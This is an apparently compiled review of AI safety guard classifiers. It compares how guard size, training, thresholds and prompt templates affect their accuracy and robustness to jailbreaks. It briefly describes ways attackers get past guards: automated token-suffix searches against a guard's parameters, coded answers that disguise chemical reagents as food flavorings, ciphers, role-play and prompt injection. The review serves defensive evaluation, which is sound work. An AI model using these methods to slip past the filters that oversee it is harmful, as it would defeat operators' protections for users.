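# Classifier size and the adversarial robustness of safety guard models

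## What a guard model is and how its robustness is measured

A guard model, or guard, is a classifier that reads what users send to a language model (the guarded model), what that model answers, or both, and blocks harmful content. Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are two well-known examples. Chatbot operators use guards because the guarded model's training to refuse dangerous requests sometimes fails, especially against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get harmful help that a model would otherwise refuse to give.

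Most guards are themselves language models, with between a few hundred million and tens of billions of parameters. A larger guard takes more compute for every request it screens. Published evidence conflicts on whether the extra size makes a guard harder to fool, and on whether a developer would gain more by enlarging the guarded model instead. Part of the conflict arises because researchers use "robustness" for several different quantities.

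### Where the guard sits

An input classifier reads only the user's prompt, before the guarded model processes it. Blocking a prompt at this stage avoids running the guarded model, as Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* points out. An output classifier reads only the answer, so it can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking prompt, but it can miss an answer written in code. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who told a model to refer to chemical reagents as food flavorings. Such an answer looks harmless without the prompt that set up the code. An exchange classifier reads the answer together with its prompt, so it also sees the instructions that set up the code.

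Output and exchange classifiers can score an answer once it is complete or while the guarded model is still generating it. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A streaming guard scores the partial answer after every token or every few tokens and cuts it off if the score gets too high. Streaming shortens the user's wait, but the guard has to classify incomplete answers.

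Another kind of guard works inside the model it protects. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defenses, classes these guards separately from those that act before or after the model runs. The simplest is the linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. Only someone with access to those numbers can use a probe.

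### Two ways to build one

One way to build a guard model is to fine-tune a language model, that is, train it further on labelled examples, to write a verdict. In *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the guard is given a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, and the required output format. It then writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the verdict is "unsafe", adds the categories violated.

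A written verdict also yields a score. Before a language model writes a token it assigns a probability to every token it might write, and the probability of "unsafe" in first place measures how strongly the guard leans that way. Google's guard, which *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes, answers "Yes" or "No" to the question whether a text violates a policy. In its simplest setting the score is

s(x) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

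If the guard gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

The other construction classifies text without writing a label. In an ordinary language model, the last matrix turns the internal representation of the text into one value for each token in the vocabulary. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, replace that matrix with a classification head, a small layer with outputs only for the classes, which makes the model slightly smaller. A head also suits streaming, where the guard checks an answer as it is generated. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, train theirs to predict at every token whether the whole answer will turn out harmful. The Qwen3Guard family contains both constructions. Its "Gen" models write labels, while its "Stream" models have one head for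 prompts and another for responses (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025).

Some guards give the operator only a label, with no score to adjust. Guards that write out their reasoning first can be similarly hard to adjust, because their verdict probabilities are almost all at zero or one, which leaves no range for tuning, according to *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026). Qwen3Guard's label-writing models partly address this with a third label, "controversial", which the operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

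### Parameter count and cost

A guard's size is its parameter count N, the number of values that training adjusts. Two guards with the same N can differ in their training data, their labels and the language model they started from, so comparing guards from different developers does not isolate the effect of size.

Parameter counts also differ in what they include. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) leaves out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. This matters for small models, though hardly for large ones, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that ignoring embeddings can bias estimates. For example, a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens with 1,000 numbers each takes up 150 million parameters, a quarter of the total in a guard model with 600 million.

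As a rule of thumb, a model with N parameters performs about 2N arithmetic operations to read one token, because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A guarded model with 70 billion parameters therefore performs about 140 billion operations per token. An exchange classifier with 8 billion parameters that reads every token once adds about 16 billion, or 11 percent.

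The full formula from Kaplan and colleagues is 2N + 2 × layers × context length × width, where width is the length of the model's internal vectors. The second term grows with the length of the text. In models with their standard proportions, it equals the first term when the number of tokens is 12 times the width, which is about 49,000 tokens for a width of 4,096 and about 12,000 for a width of 1,024. Using 2N alone therefore understates the compute that small guards need for long conversations.

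It also assumes that the guard reads each token once. A guard that writes out its label may have to reread from the beginning each time it checks an answer in progress. If it does this every 32 tokens, it reads 1,760 tokens to check a 320-token answer, 5.5 times the answer's length. A classification head that scores token by token avoids this rereading.

### The threshold and the measures

A guard with a score needs a decision rule. The operator picks a threshold t, and the guard blocks a text x if s(x) ≥ t. Suppose a researcher tests a small guard on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts with t = 0.5, and it flags 80 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones. The common measures are then:

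- True-positive rate, also called recall: the share of harmful items flagged, 80/100 = 80 percent.
- False-positive rate: the share of harmless items flagged, 10/100 = 10 percent.
- F1: the harmonic mean of recall and precision, precision being the share of flagged items that really are harmful (here 80/90). It equals 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses), so 160 / (160 + 10 + 20) = 0.84.
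- Balanced accuracy: the average of the share of harmful items flagged and the share of harmless items passed, (0.80 + 0.90)/2 = 0.85.
- Attack success rate: the share of attacks that achieve their aim. If every harmful prompt here is an attack and the aim is only to get past the guard, it is 20 percent.

A guard's operating point is its true-positive rate and false-positive rate at the chosen threshold. The example below uses invented numbers for the same small guard at three thresholds and a larger guard at two.

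| Guard | Threshold | Harmful flagged (of 100) | Harmless flagged (of 100) | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.8 | 60 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Small | 0.5 | 80 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Small | 0.2 | 95 | 35 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Large | 0.5 | 74 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Large | 0.3 | 88 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Lowering the small guard's threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts the attack success rate from 20 percent to 5 percent, but it does not improve the classifier. All 200 prompts keep the same scores, and the guard catches 15 more attacks but also blocks 25 more harmless prompts. A better classifier would score more of the harmful prompts above the harmless ones.

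At the default threshold of t = 0.5, the small guard catches 80 attacks and the large one catches 74. Their F1 scores are about equal, but the small guard blocks five times as many harmless prompts. When the two are compared at the same false positive rate, the large guard catches more attacks, 74 to 60 at 2 percent and 88 to 80 at 10 percent. The small guard catches more at t = 0.5 only because it flags prompts more readily.

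Guards of two sizes are therefore comparable only at an equal false-positive rate or over the whole range of thresholds. Using the same threshold for both is not enough, because the same number can mean different things in different guards. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) notes that a guard may rank texts well and still assign them unreliable probabilities. Another drawback of F1 is that it changes with the proportion of harmful prompts in the test set. If the small guard at t = 0.5 is tested on 1,000 prompts of which 70 are harmful, about the proportion in the ToxicChat benchmark of real user prompts, its F1 falls from 0.84 to 0.51 even though its true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same.

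Researchers who fix the false-positive rate usually choose a low one, because nearly all real traffic is harmless and a guard with a 10 percent false-positive rate would refuse 100,000 of every million legitimate requests. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) compares detectors at 5 percent and at 1 percent, and Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Measuring rates this low requires large samples, because one false alarm among 100 harmless prompts is already 1 percent. The false-positive rate at a given threshold can also change from one sample to another. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) sets its thresholds on 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts and then repeats the exercise on a second collection, where the same thresholds give different false-positive rates.

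Inan and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every possible threshold. The area measures how well a guard ranks harmful content above safe content, without requiring a choice of t. But it also includes thresholds that no operator would use, so one guard can have a larger area than another and still perform worse at the 1 percent false positive rate where it would run.

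### What counts as a successful attack

Studies often define attack success rate differently. Wang and colleagues measure two rates: the pass-guardrail rate, which is the share of attacks that the guard lets through, and the attack success rate, which counts only those that also get a harmful answer from the guarded model. If a guard lets through 20 of 100 jailbreaks, and the guarded model refuses 12 of those and answers the other 8 harmfully, the pass-guardrail rate is 20 percent and the attack success rate is 8 percent. A guarded model that is better at refusing jailbreaks lowers the attack success rate even if the guard stays the same.

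Howe and colleagues, who attack classifiers directly, count only items that the classifier got right before the attack. Suppose a guard flags 80 of 100 plain harmful prompts, and an attack on those 80 gets 28 through. The attack success rate is 28/80, or 35 percent, although 48 of the 100 prompts now pass, including the 20 that the guard missed before the attack. Excluding those 20 makes sense because failing to recognize a plain harmful request shows a lack of ability and doesn't measure robustness.

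### Ordinary prompts, fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

Many guard benchmarks consist largely of ordinary harmful prompts, such as a plain request for instructions to build a bomb. A guard may recognize all of these but miss the same requests when they are written in a cipher or placed inside a role-play. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) therefore treats a system's baseline safety and its robustness to jailbreaks as related but separate properties.

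A fixed attack set consists of adversarial prompts written in advance. Every guard faces the same prompts, so the test is easy to run, repeat and use for comparing guards of different sizes. It represents a weak attacker, whom *Beyond AUROC* describes as submitting published jailbreaks without having access to the detector or optimizing against it. Scores can also be inflated if the guard's training data included the same tricks. Cunningham and colleagues address this by testing only on attacks from people whose attempts never entered the training data. It is harder to correct for the age of the attacks. Sharma and colleagues replayed attacks from an earlier contest on an improved system, and cautioned that the results might not be fully representative because nobody had aimed those attacks at the new system.

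An adaptive attack is one that the attacker adjusts to the particular guard. An attacker who has the guard's parameters can automate the search by appending a short string of tokens to the prompt, computing which token substitutions would push the guard furthest toward the wrong answer, keeping the best one and repeating. Howe and colleagues run such a search separately for each prompt. People without the parameters can search by hand, rewording whatever the guard blocks. Anthropic, which published both *Constitutional Classifiers* papers, pays outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most harmful questions in a domain. The defender can adapt too, for instance through adversarial training, which trains the guard further on examples that fooled it, now correctly labeled.

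The result of an adaptive test depends on how hard the attacker tried, so it is hard to interpret without the number of search steps, queries or hours. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues report serious breaches per thousand queries. When guards differ in size, equal effort could mean equal steps or equal compute. Every step of an automated search runs the guard, so by the 2N rule a step against a guard of 8 billion parameters takes ten times as much compute as a step against one of 0.8 billion. A larger guard that looks no more robust after the same number of steps may still take more compute to break.

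## Guard families released at several sizes

Several developers release the same guard at two or three sizes. Models in the same family usually share training data and labels, so comparing them helps isolate the effect of size. Developers also publish benchmark scores for each size. For most families, these scores come from fixed test sets with more ordinary prompts than jailbreaks.

### Qwen3Guard at three sizes

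The Qwen team at Alibaba made Qwen3Guard by fine-tuning its general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters (0.6B, 4B and 8B). According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the training set holds more than 1.19 million examples, about 41 percent of them prompts and the rest responses. People labeled some of the examples, and larger Qwen models, including one with 235 billion parameters, labeled the rest by voting. The team then refined the labels by distillation, in which smaller models learn from the answers of a large "teacher" model. It split the data in two, trained models on one part and used them to correct the labels in the other, with a 32B model as the teacher. All three guards therefore learned from the judgments of much larger models, which may partly explain why the smallest does so well.

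On seven sets of English prompts, the label-writing guards reach average F1 scores of 88.1, 89.3 and 90.0 out of 100, from smallest to largest. On seven sets of English responses, they reach 82.0, 83.7 and 83.9. Making the guard 13 times larger adds 1.9 points in both cases, and most of the gain comes from the increase from 0.6B to 4B.

The table below gives scores on two of the benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuardTest. HarmBench's prompts are plain requests for harmful help, while nearly half of WildGuardTest's are adversarial. Only the strict mode counts "controversial" texts as unsafe. The fixed-mode averages are calculated from the scores on the seven individual prompt sets.

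| Test (F1) | Mode | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench prompts | Strict | 98.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench prompts | Loose | 96.1 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| WildGuardTest prompts | Strict | 87.7 | 85.6 | 88.9 |
| WildGuardTest prompts | Loose | 85.1 | 85.1 | 85.6 |
| HarmBench responses | Strict | 85.0 | 86.7 | 87.2 |
| HarmBench responses | Loose | 82.6 | 86.7 | 86.5 |
| WildGuardTest responses | Strict | 76.3 | 79.5 | 78.9 |
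| WildGuardTest responses | Loose | 77.3 | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| Average, seven prompt sets | Strict | 84.7 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Average, seven prompt sets | Loose | 84.6 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Average, seven prompt sets | Better of the two for each set | 88.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 |

HarmBench's prompts leave almost no room for a larger guard to improve. On WildGuardTest prompts, the 4B guard's strict-mode score of 85.6, which is lower than the 0.6B guard's, is probably a misprint. A later table in the same report lists it as 88.4. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) retested the family in strict mode in *REALGUARD*, a paper on a newer guard, and got 88.5, 89.2 and 89.7. If 88.4 is right, the 4B guard's average rises from 89.3 to 89.7, and the 8B guard leads it by only 0.3 points.

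Size makes more difference outside English. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of harmful and harmless prompts, the average score rises with size from 74.8 to 81.6 to 85.0. In strict mode, the English scores on that benchmark range from 90.2 to 92.1, while the average over 30 less well covered languages rises from 72.2 to 83.9. This is the largest effect of size in the Qwen results, and it matters for robustness because an attacker can easily translate a request. The effect does not appear on every multilingual test, since the 4B guard scores 78.1 on responses in several languages and the 8B guard scores 77.6.

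The streaming versions also peak at 4B in English. They average 86.3, 89.1 and 88.3 on prompts and 79.2, 81.8 and 81.1 on responses.

### What the strict and loose modes do to the averages

The Qwen team trained models on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples and labeled a text "controversial" when the models disagreed on it. The loose and strict modes suit different benchmarks because the benchmarks have different thresholds for what counts as unsafe. The 8B guard scores 82.8 on ToxicChat in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode. On Aegis, a stricter benchmark from Nvidia, it scores 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode.

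The published averages use whichever mode scores higher on each benchmark. An operator cannot do this without knowing the correct labels. Using one mode for all seven prompt sets lowers the 8B guard's average from 90.0 to about 86. The gap between the smallest and the largest guard changes little, from 1.9 points to 1.5 in strict mode and 1.7 in loose mode.

Picking the better mode therefore barely affects the comparison between sizes, but it favors Qwen3Guard over guards with only one mode. In the team's own tests, two 7B guards from other developers, WildGuard and PolyGuard-Qwen, average 85.8 and 87.0 on the same prompts. PolyGuard-Qwen scores higher than even the 8B Qwen3Guard does in either fixed mode. The team's claim that its 0.6B guard rivals or exceeds guards more than ten times larger is also weaker on prompts once the mode is fixed, because the 0.6B guard then averages below 85.

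Mode affects recall far more than size does. In the retest by Liu, Li and colleagues, the 0.6B guard in strict mode has an average recall of 94.0 percent on harmful requests, while the 8B guard in loose mode has 78.0 percent. The 8B guard is still more accurate overall, at 91.4 percent compared with 83.9 percent for the 0.6B guard, because it flags fewer harmless requests.

### ShieldGemma and the choice of threshold

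Google's ShieldGemma comes in 2B, 9B and 27B versions, fine-tuned from Gemma 2 models. Its training set had 10,500 examples, less than one percent of Qwen3Guard's. *ShieldGemma* reports each guard's best F1 at any threshold and the area under its precision-recall curve, so a badly placed default threshold does not lower either score.

The three sizes perform similarly by these measures. On Google's own test prompts, the best F1 scores, from smallest guard to largest, are 0.825, 0.828 and 0.830, and on its test responses they are 0.743, 0.753 and 0.758. On ToxicChat, an outside benchmark, the area rises with size, from 0.778 to 0.782 to 0.811. On another, a moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022, it rises from 0.887 to 0.907 and then falls to 0.886, so the 27B guard does no better than the 2B. Averaged over the two outside benchmarks, the 9B and 27B guards lead the 2B by 1.2 and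 1.7 percentage points. Google's team takes this as a sign that the larger guards generalize slightly better to new kinds of harm and styles of text, but says further experiments are needed to confirm this.

The Qwen team also tested the two larger versions. The 27B guard did better than the 9B guard on responses, averaging 65.9 against 62.2, but not on English prompts, where it averaged 70.0 against 70.4. On WildGuardTest, the prompt set with the most jailbreaks, the 27B guard scored 54.3 and the 9B guard 54.2.

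A third set of results, from *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), is very different. Liu, Gao and colleagues tested the 2B and 9B versions for comparison with their own guard and found average prompt F1 scores of 9.4 and 68.8. Size is unlikely to explain this 59-point gap. On ToxicChat, the 2B scores 6.9 in their test, but Google reports 70.4 for the same guard at its best threshold, slightly above the 69.4 it reports for the 9B. This pattern could arise if the guard ranks texts well but rarely gives harmful ones a probability above the default threshold, or if the two tests gave it different instructions.

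### Llama Guard across generations

Meta's Llama Guard models seem to perform worse as they get larger. In the Qwen team's tests, Llama Guard 3 8B averages 79.4 on English prompts and Llama Guard 4 12B averages 75.9. On responses, they average 70.7 and 67.5, respectively.

*TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that reason before answering, lists different base models and training data for the two guards. Meta built the 8B guard on Llama 3.1 and trained it on a public dataset of human preferences and in-house data. It built the 12B guard on Llama 4 and trained it on in-house data alone. The lower scores could come from the new base model, the new data or a change in what Meta counts as unsafe, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the 4 billion extra parameters.

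Llama Guard 3 also has a 1B version, which makes a fairer comparison, although that version is built on Llama 3.2. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper presenting a competing guard, gives error rates for both sizes on a set of clean requests and a set of altered ("augmented") ones.

| Guard | Clean: harmful missed | Clean: harmless flagged | Clean: F1 | Altered: harmful missed | Altered: harmless flagged | Altered: F1 |
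|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 32% | 9% | 0.48 | 27% | 13% | 0.77 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 43% | 2% | 0.61 | 38% | 8% | 0.72 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 38% | 7% | 0.49 | 16% | 24% | 0.78 |

The 1B guard flags more of both the harmful and the harmless requests than the 8B guard in both tests. The 8B guard has the higher F1 on clean requests, but the 1B guard does on altered ones, because the altered set has a larger proportion of harmful requests. The published rates imply that this proportion is roughly 7 percent in the clean set and 44 percent in the altered set, so false alarms lower the 1B guard's F1 more on clean requests.

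The error rates also allow a rough comparison that does not depend on the threshold. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow two bell curves of the same width, the two error rates determine how many standard deviations apart the curves are. A greater distance means a better classifier. On clean requests, the distance is about 1.8 for the 1B guard and 2.2 for the 8B. On altered requests, it is about 1.7 for the 1B, 8B and 12B guards. By this estimate, the 8B guard is better than the 1B at judging clean requests but loses its advantage on altered ones. The estimate is approximate because the published rates are rounded and real scores may not follow bell curves.

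### Five more families

Llama Prompt Guard 2 detects jailbreaks and prompt injections rather than harmful topics. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the guarded model will read. Meta's documentation page, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, covers versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, not counting embeddings. With embeddings included, the larger version has about 0.3 billion parameters.

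IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0 comes in 2B and 8B versions, and *Granite Guardian* (2024) reports their results on a combination of harmful-content benchmarks. One of its measures is AUC, the probability that the guard scores a randomly chosen harmful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has 20B and 120B versions. The operator supplies a written policy, and the guard reasons about whether a text violates it. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) includes a test in which the guard receives several policies at once and gets credit only if its verdict is correct for every one.

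GuardReasoner also reasons before it answers. Liu, Gao and colleagues trained 1B, 3B and 8B Llama models on about 127,500 examples with reasoning steps written by GPT-4o. REALGUARD starts from those three guards and replaces most of the written reasoning with a few rounds of internal computation, which makes it 12 to 16 times faster. Liu, Li and colleagues also tested both families on adversarial prompts alone.

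| Family | Sizes | Test | Scores in order of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 22M, 86M | English jailbreaks, recall at 1% false positives | 88.7%, 97.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 22M, 86M | AgentDojo, attacks prevented at a 3% loss of usefulness | 78.4%, 81.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 2B, 8B | Combined harm benchmarks, AUC | 0.782, 0.871 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 2B, 8B | Combined harm benchmarks, F1 | 67.4, 75.8 |
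| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B, 120B | Several policies at once, accuracy | 43.6%, 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B, 120B | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, F1 | 82.9, 82.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B, 120B | ToxicChat, F1 | 79.9, 79.3 |
| GuardReasoner | 1B, 3B, 8B | Six prompt benchmarks, F1 | 77.7, 80.8, 81.1 |
| GuardReasoner | 1B, 3B, 8B | Five response benchmarks, F1 | 79.1, 80.8, 81.2 |
| GuardReasoner | 1B, 3B, 8B | Adversarial prompts only, F1 | 92.0, 94.0, 93.6 |
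| REALGUARD | 1B, 3B, 8B | Six prompt benchmarks, F1 | 79.3, 81.3, 82.8 |
| REALGUARD | 1B, 3B, 8B | Five response benchmarks, F1 | 79.8, 81.4, 81.6 |
| REALGUARD | 1B, 3B, 8B | Adversarial prompts only, F1 | 89.2, 94.1, 92.6 |

Prompt Guard 2 and Granite Guardian show the clearest benefit from size, and they show it on measures that do not depend on a default threshold. At the same false-positive rate, the smaller Prompt Guard 2 model misses 11.3 percent of English jailbreaks and the larger one misses 2.5 percent, but the smaller model takes about a fifth of the time per check. On multilingual data, the smaller model has an AUC of 0.942 and the larger model 0.995. Much of that gap is probably due to their different base models, because only the larger model's base had multilingual training.

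### How much training matters beside size

In several of these families, a change in training affects the scores more than a change in size. The first Prompt Guard and the larger version 2 model both have 86 million parameters and the same type of base model, but at a 1 percent false-positive rate, the first caught 21.2 percent of English jailbreaks and the second caught 97.5 percent. Meta attributes the improvement to a new training objective that penalizes overconfident scores on harmless prompts, though version 2 also had more training data. The smaller version 2 model, with 22 million parameters, still catches four times as many attacks as the first Prompt Guard.

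The same holds for gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI made from its ordinary gpt-oss models. On the test with several policies, the ordinary 20B model scores 32.1 percent and the 120B model scores 32.5 percent. Guard training raises these scores by 11.5 and 13.8 points, respectively, whereas the finished 120B guard scores 2.7 points higher than the 20B guard despite being six times as large. OpenAI also notes that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still outperform either guard.

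Liu, Gao and colleagues varied both model size and the amount of training data for GuardReasoner, using the guards after the first of two training stages. With about 100,400 training examples, the 1B, 3B and 8B guards had prompt F1 scores of 76.1, 77.7 and 77.8. With all 127,500, they scored 78.6, 80.0 and 80.4. The 1B guard trained on the full set outscored the 8B guard trained on the smaller one. The full set had about 27,000 more examples, which matches the number from a single source, BeaverTails, so it may have helped as much through its variety as its volume.

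Many differences between neighboring sizes are also small enough to be due to chance. Liu, Li and colleagues trained each REALGUARD size three times with different random seeds. The 8B guard's F1 had a standard deviation across runs of 1.7 points on ToxicChat and 4.1 on HarmBench prompts. When a family has only one training run per size, readers can't tell whether a one-point gain is due to chance.

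Errors in the benchmark labels add further uncertainty. When annotators reviewed GuardReasoner's apparent mistakes, they decided that many of the original labels were wrong, and correcting them raised the 8B guard's average on prompts from 81.1 to 89.9. This 8.8-point increase is more than twice the 3.4-point gap between the 1B and 8B guards, though the annotators had read the guard's explanations, which may have swayed them.

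### Adversarial prompts by size

Only two of the six prompt benchmarks behind GuardReasoner's average, ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, include adversarial prompts. The three sizes score 72.4, 78.2 and 78.8 on ToxicChat and 87.4, 89.0 and 89.2 on WildGuardTest. Liu, Gao and colleagues cite their guard's gains over other guards on such benchmarks, particularly ToxicChat, as evidence of robustness to attacks. But the adversarial test by Liu, Li and colleagues draws only 89 prompts from ToxicChat's 2,853, so a guard could improve its ToxicChat score considerably without recognizing any more jailbreaks.

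A more direct test uses only adversarial prompts, 3,095 in total, from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and WildJailbreak (a collection of jailbreak-style prompts). In both GuardReasoner and REALGUARD, the 3B guard scores highest on this test, although the 8B guard leads on the ordinary benchmarks. The 3B guard leads by 0.3 points in one family and 1.5 in the other, and a different random seed could produce differences of that size.

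F1 is also a poor measure for this test. WildJailbreak supplies 2,210 of the prompts, which the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes as 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless. A guard that flagged every one of them would have an F1 of 2 × 2,000 / (2 × 2,000 + 210), or 95.0. The REALGUARD guards, from smallest to largest, score 91.8, 97.5 and 95.7 on these prompts, so the smallest does worse than flagging everything and the largest does only 0.7 points better. Without the false-positive rates, these scores cannot show whether the 3B guard is better at recognizing jailbreaks or just flags more prompts.

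OpenAI publishes jailbreak results for both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard, but they measure how well each model resists giving harmful help itself, not how well it recognizes attacks on another model, which is a guard's job. The testers used the models as chatbots, gave them jailbreak prompts, and measured how often the replies were safe. The 120B model gave safe replies 98 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the kind of harm, and the 20B model 92 to 96 percent.

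The Prompt Guard 2 figures are the best evidence from a developer that a larger guard catches more jailbreaks, because they were measured at a fixed false-positive rate on a private benchmark built from different datasets than the training data. However, Meta warns that attackers may develop methods specifically to get past the guard, and these figures, like the other scores by size, come from a fixed test set. The other scores show mostly small gains in accuracy, with exceptions such as Granite Guardian, and independent testers have found that smaller guards do better in some of the same families. None of these scores measures how much harder an attacker would have to work to defeat the larger guard.

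## Independent tests in which smaller guards scored higher

Developers' own scores mostly rise a little with size, but an independent test found the reverse in two of the same families. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten open guards on a fixed set of prompts. ShieldGemma 2B classified 62.4 percent of the prompts correctly and ShieldGemma 9B 54.7 percent. Llama Guard 3 1B scored 59.9 percent and Llama Guard 3 8B 48.4 percent. Young, who had expected the larger guards to do better, calls this inverse scaling and advises operators to consider smaller guards, which may generalize better.

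### How Young tested the guards

The set has 1,445 prompts, 935 that a guard should block and 510 that it should let pass. Of the harmful prompts, 700 come from two public collections of jailbreaks, many of them in circulation since 2022 or 2023, and 100 are plain harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. Young wrote the other 135 for the study, along with 10 harmless ones. Most of the new harmful prompts give the request a professional or academic pretext, or appeal to sympathy.

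The remaining 500 harmless prompts appear to be ordinary conversations from the public OpenAssistant collection. Young also lists 100 harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, but adding them would bring the total to 1,545. The false-positive rates therefore probably come from easy prompts, few of which sound dangerous.

Each guard generated one text verdict per prompt, and a program sorted the verdicts into "refuse" or "allow". The table gives the results for the two families, along with balanced accuracy, the accuracy each guard would have on an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts.

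| Guard | Accuracy, all prompts | Harmful flagged | Harmless passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.9% | 57.6% | 64.1% | 60.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48.4% | 21.8% | 97.3% | 59.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 62.4% | 44.9% | 94.3% | 69.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 54.7% | 32.2% | 95.9% | 64.1% |
| Flagging everything | 64.7% | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |

Young's 95 percent confidence intervals for the two sizes do not overlap in either family, so chance in the choice of prompts does not explain the gaps.

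### Llama Guard: a difference in readiness to flag

Nearly two thirds of the prompts are harmful, so overall accuracy favors guards that flag more prompts. A guard that flagged every prompt would score 64.7 percent, higher than seven of the ten guards Young tested.

Llama Guard 3 1B benefits from this. It flags far more of the harmful prompts than the 8B version, but it also wrongly flags more than a third of the harmless ones. On an equal mix of harmful and harmless prompts, its lead shrinks from 11.5 points to 1.3. The error rates in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* show the same pattern.

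The 8B guard may be the better classifier. If the scores again follow two bell curves, the curves calculated from Young's rates are about 0.6 standard deviations apart for the 1B guard and 1.1 for the 8B. If an operator raised the 1B guard's threshold until it flagged only 2.7 percent of harmless prompts, as the 8B does, the 1B guard would catch about 8 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 22 percent for the 8B.

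This estimate treats every error on a harmless prompt as a false alarm, which may overstate the 1B guard's false alarms. Young's program seems to have marked a reply as an error when it could not interpret it. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, for example, let 12.5 percent of the harmful prompts through but got only 49.9 percent right, which leaves 37.6 percent unaccounted for. Some of the 1B Llama Guard's errors could have the same cause. Its error rate of 36 percent on ordinary conversations seems too high for a guard that flagged only 9 to 13 percent of harmless requests in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*.

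A model's readiness to flag content can mislead in other size comparisons too. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5 models as hate-speech moderators. They found that the 2B model kept a higher accuracy under attack than the 4B and 9B models only because it labeled nearly everything hateful. It correctly judged just 5.04 percent of the normal posts in one dataset and 0.89 percent in another.

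### ShieldGemma: a lead that partly survives

The ShieldGemma result is harder to dismiss. The 2B guard caught 420 of the 935 harmful prompts, compared with 301 for the 9B guard, and wrongly flagged 29 of the 510 harmless prompts, compared with 21. Its lead in accuracy shrinks only from 7.7 points to about 5.5 on an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts. By the bell-curve estimate, the 2B guard would still catch about 39 percent of the harmful prompts at the 9B's false-positive rate, compared with the 9B's 32 percent, so it would keep roughly half of its lead in recall.

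However, the 2B guard's score depends heavily on the instructions that accompany each prompt. Young ran five of the guards with seven different templates, including the formats of several developers and a minimal generic one. ShieldGemma 2B scored from 48.6 to 69.3 percent, a range of 20.7 points, which is well over twice the gap between the two sizes. It did best with a template designed for a different guard. Llama Guard 3 1B varied by 3.3 points and Qwen3Guard 8B by 1.0.

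Young did not include ShieldGemma 9B in this experiment. The 2B guard scored higher than the 9B's only available score with six of the seven templates, and 6 points lower with the generic template. The 9B might be just as sensitive to the template, in which case a different one could have raised its score above the 2B's.

Other tests of the same two guards disagree widely. The 9B scored far higher in the *GuardReasoner* test, but the two guards scored almost the same in Google's test when each used its best threshold. Because the results vary so much, the template and the threshold probably matter more than the 7 billion extra parameters.

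The task may also fall partly outside ShieldGemma's scope. Artificial Analysis notes that ShieldGemma is advertised as covering only four categories of harm. A jailbreak that sets up a role-play without asking for anything specific may fit none of them, and Young reports that role-play jailbreaks were among the prompts that most guards missed. On such prompts, the comparison would depend on how loosely each guard applies its policy.

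### Whether larger guards overfit

Young suggests overfitting as a possible explanation. A larger guard has more capacity to memorize patterns in its training data and in public benchmarks, so it may generalize less well to new attacks. The 145 new prompts allow a rough check, because no guard could have seen them in training. If Young is right, the larger guard in each family should show a bigger drop in score from public prompts to new ones.

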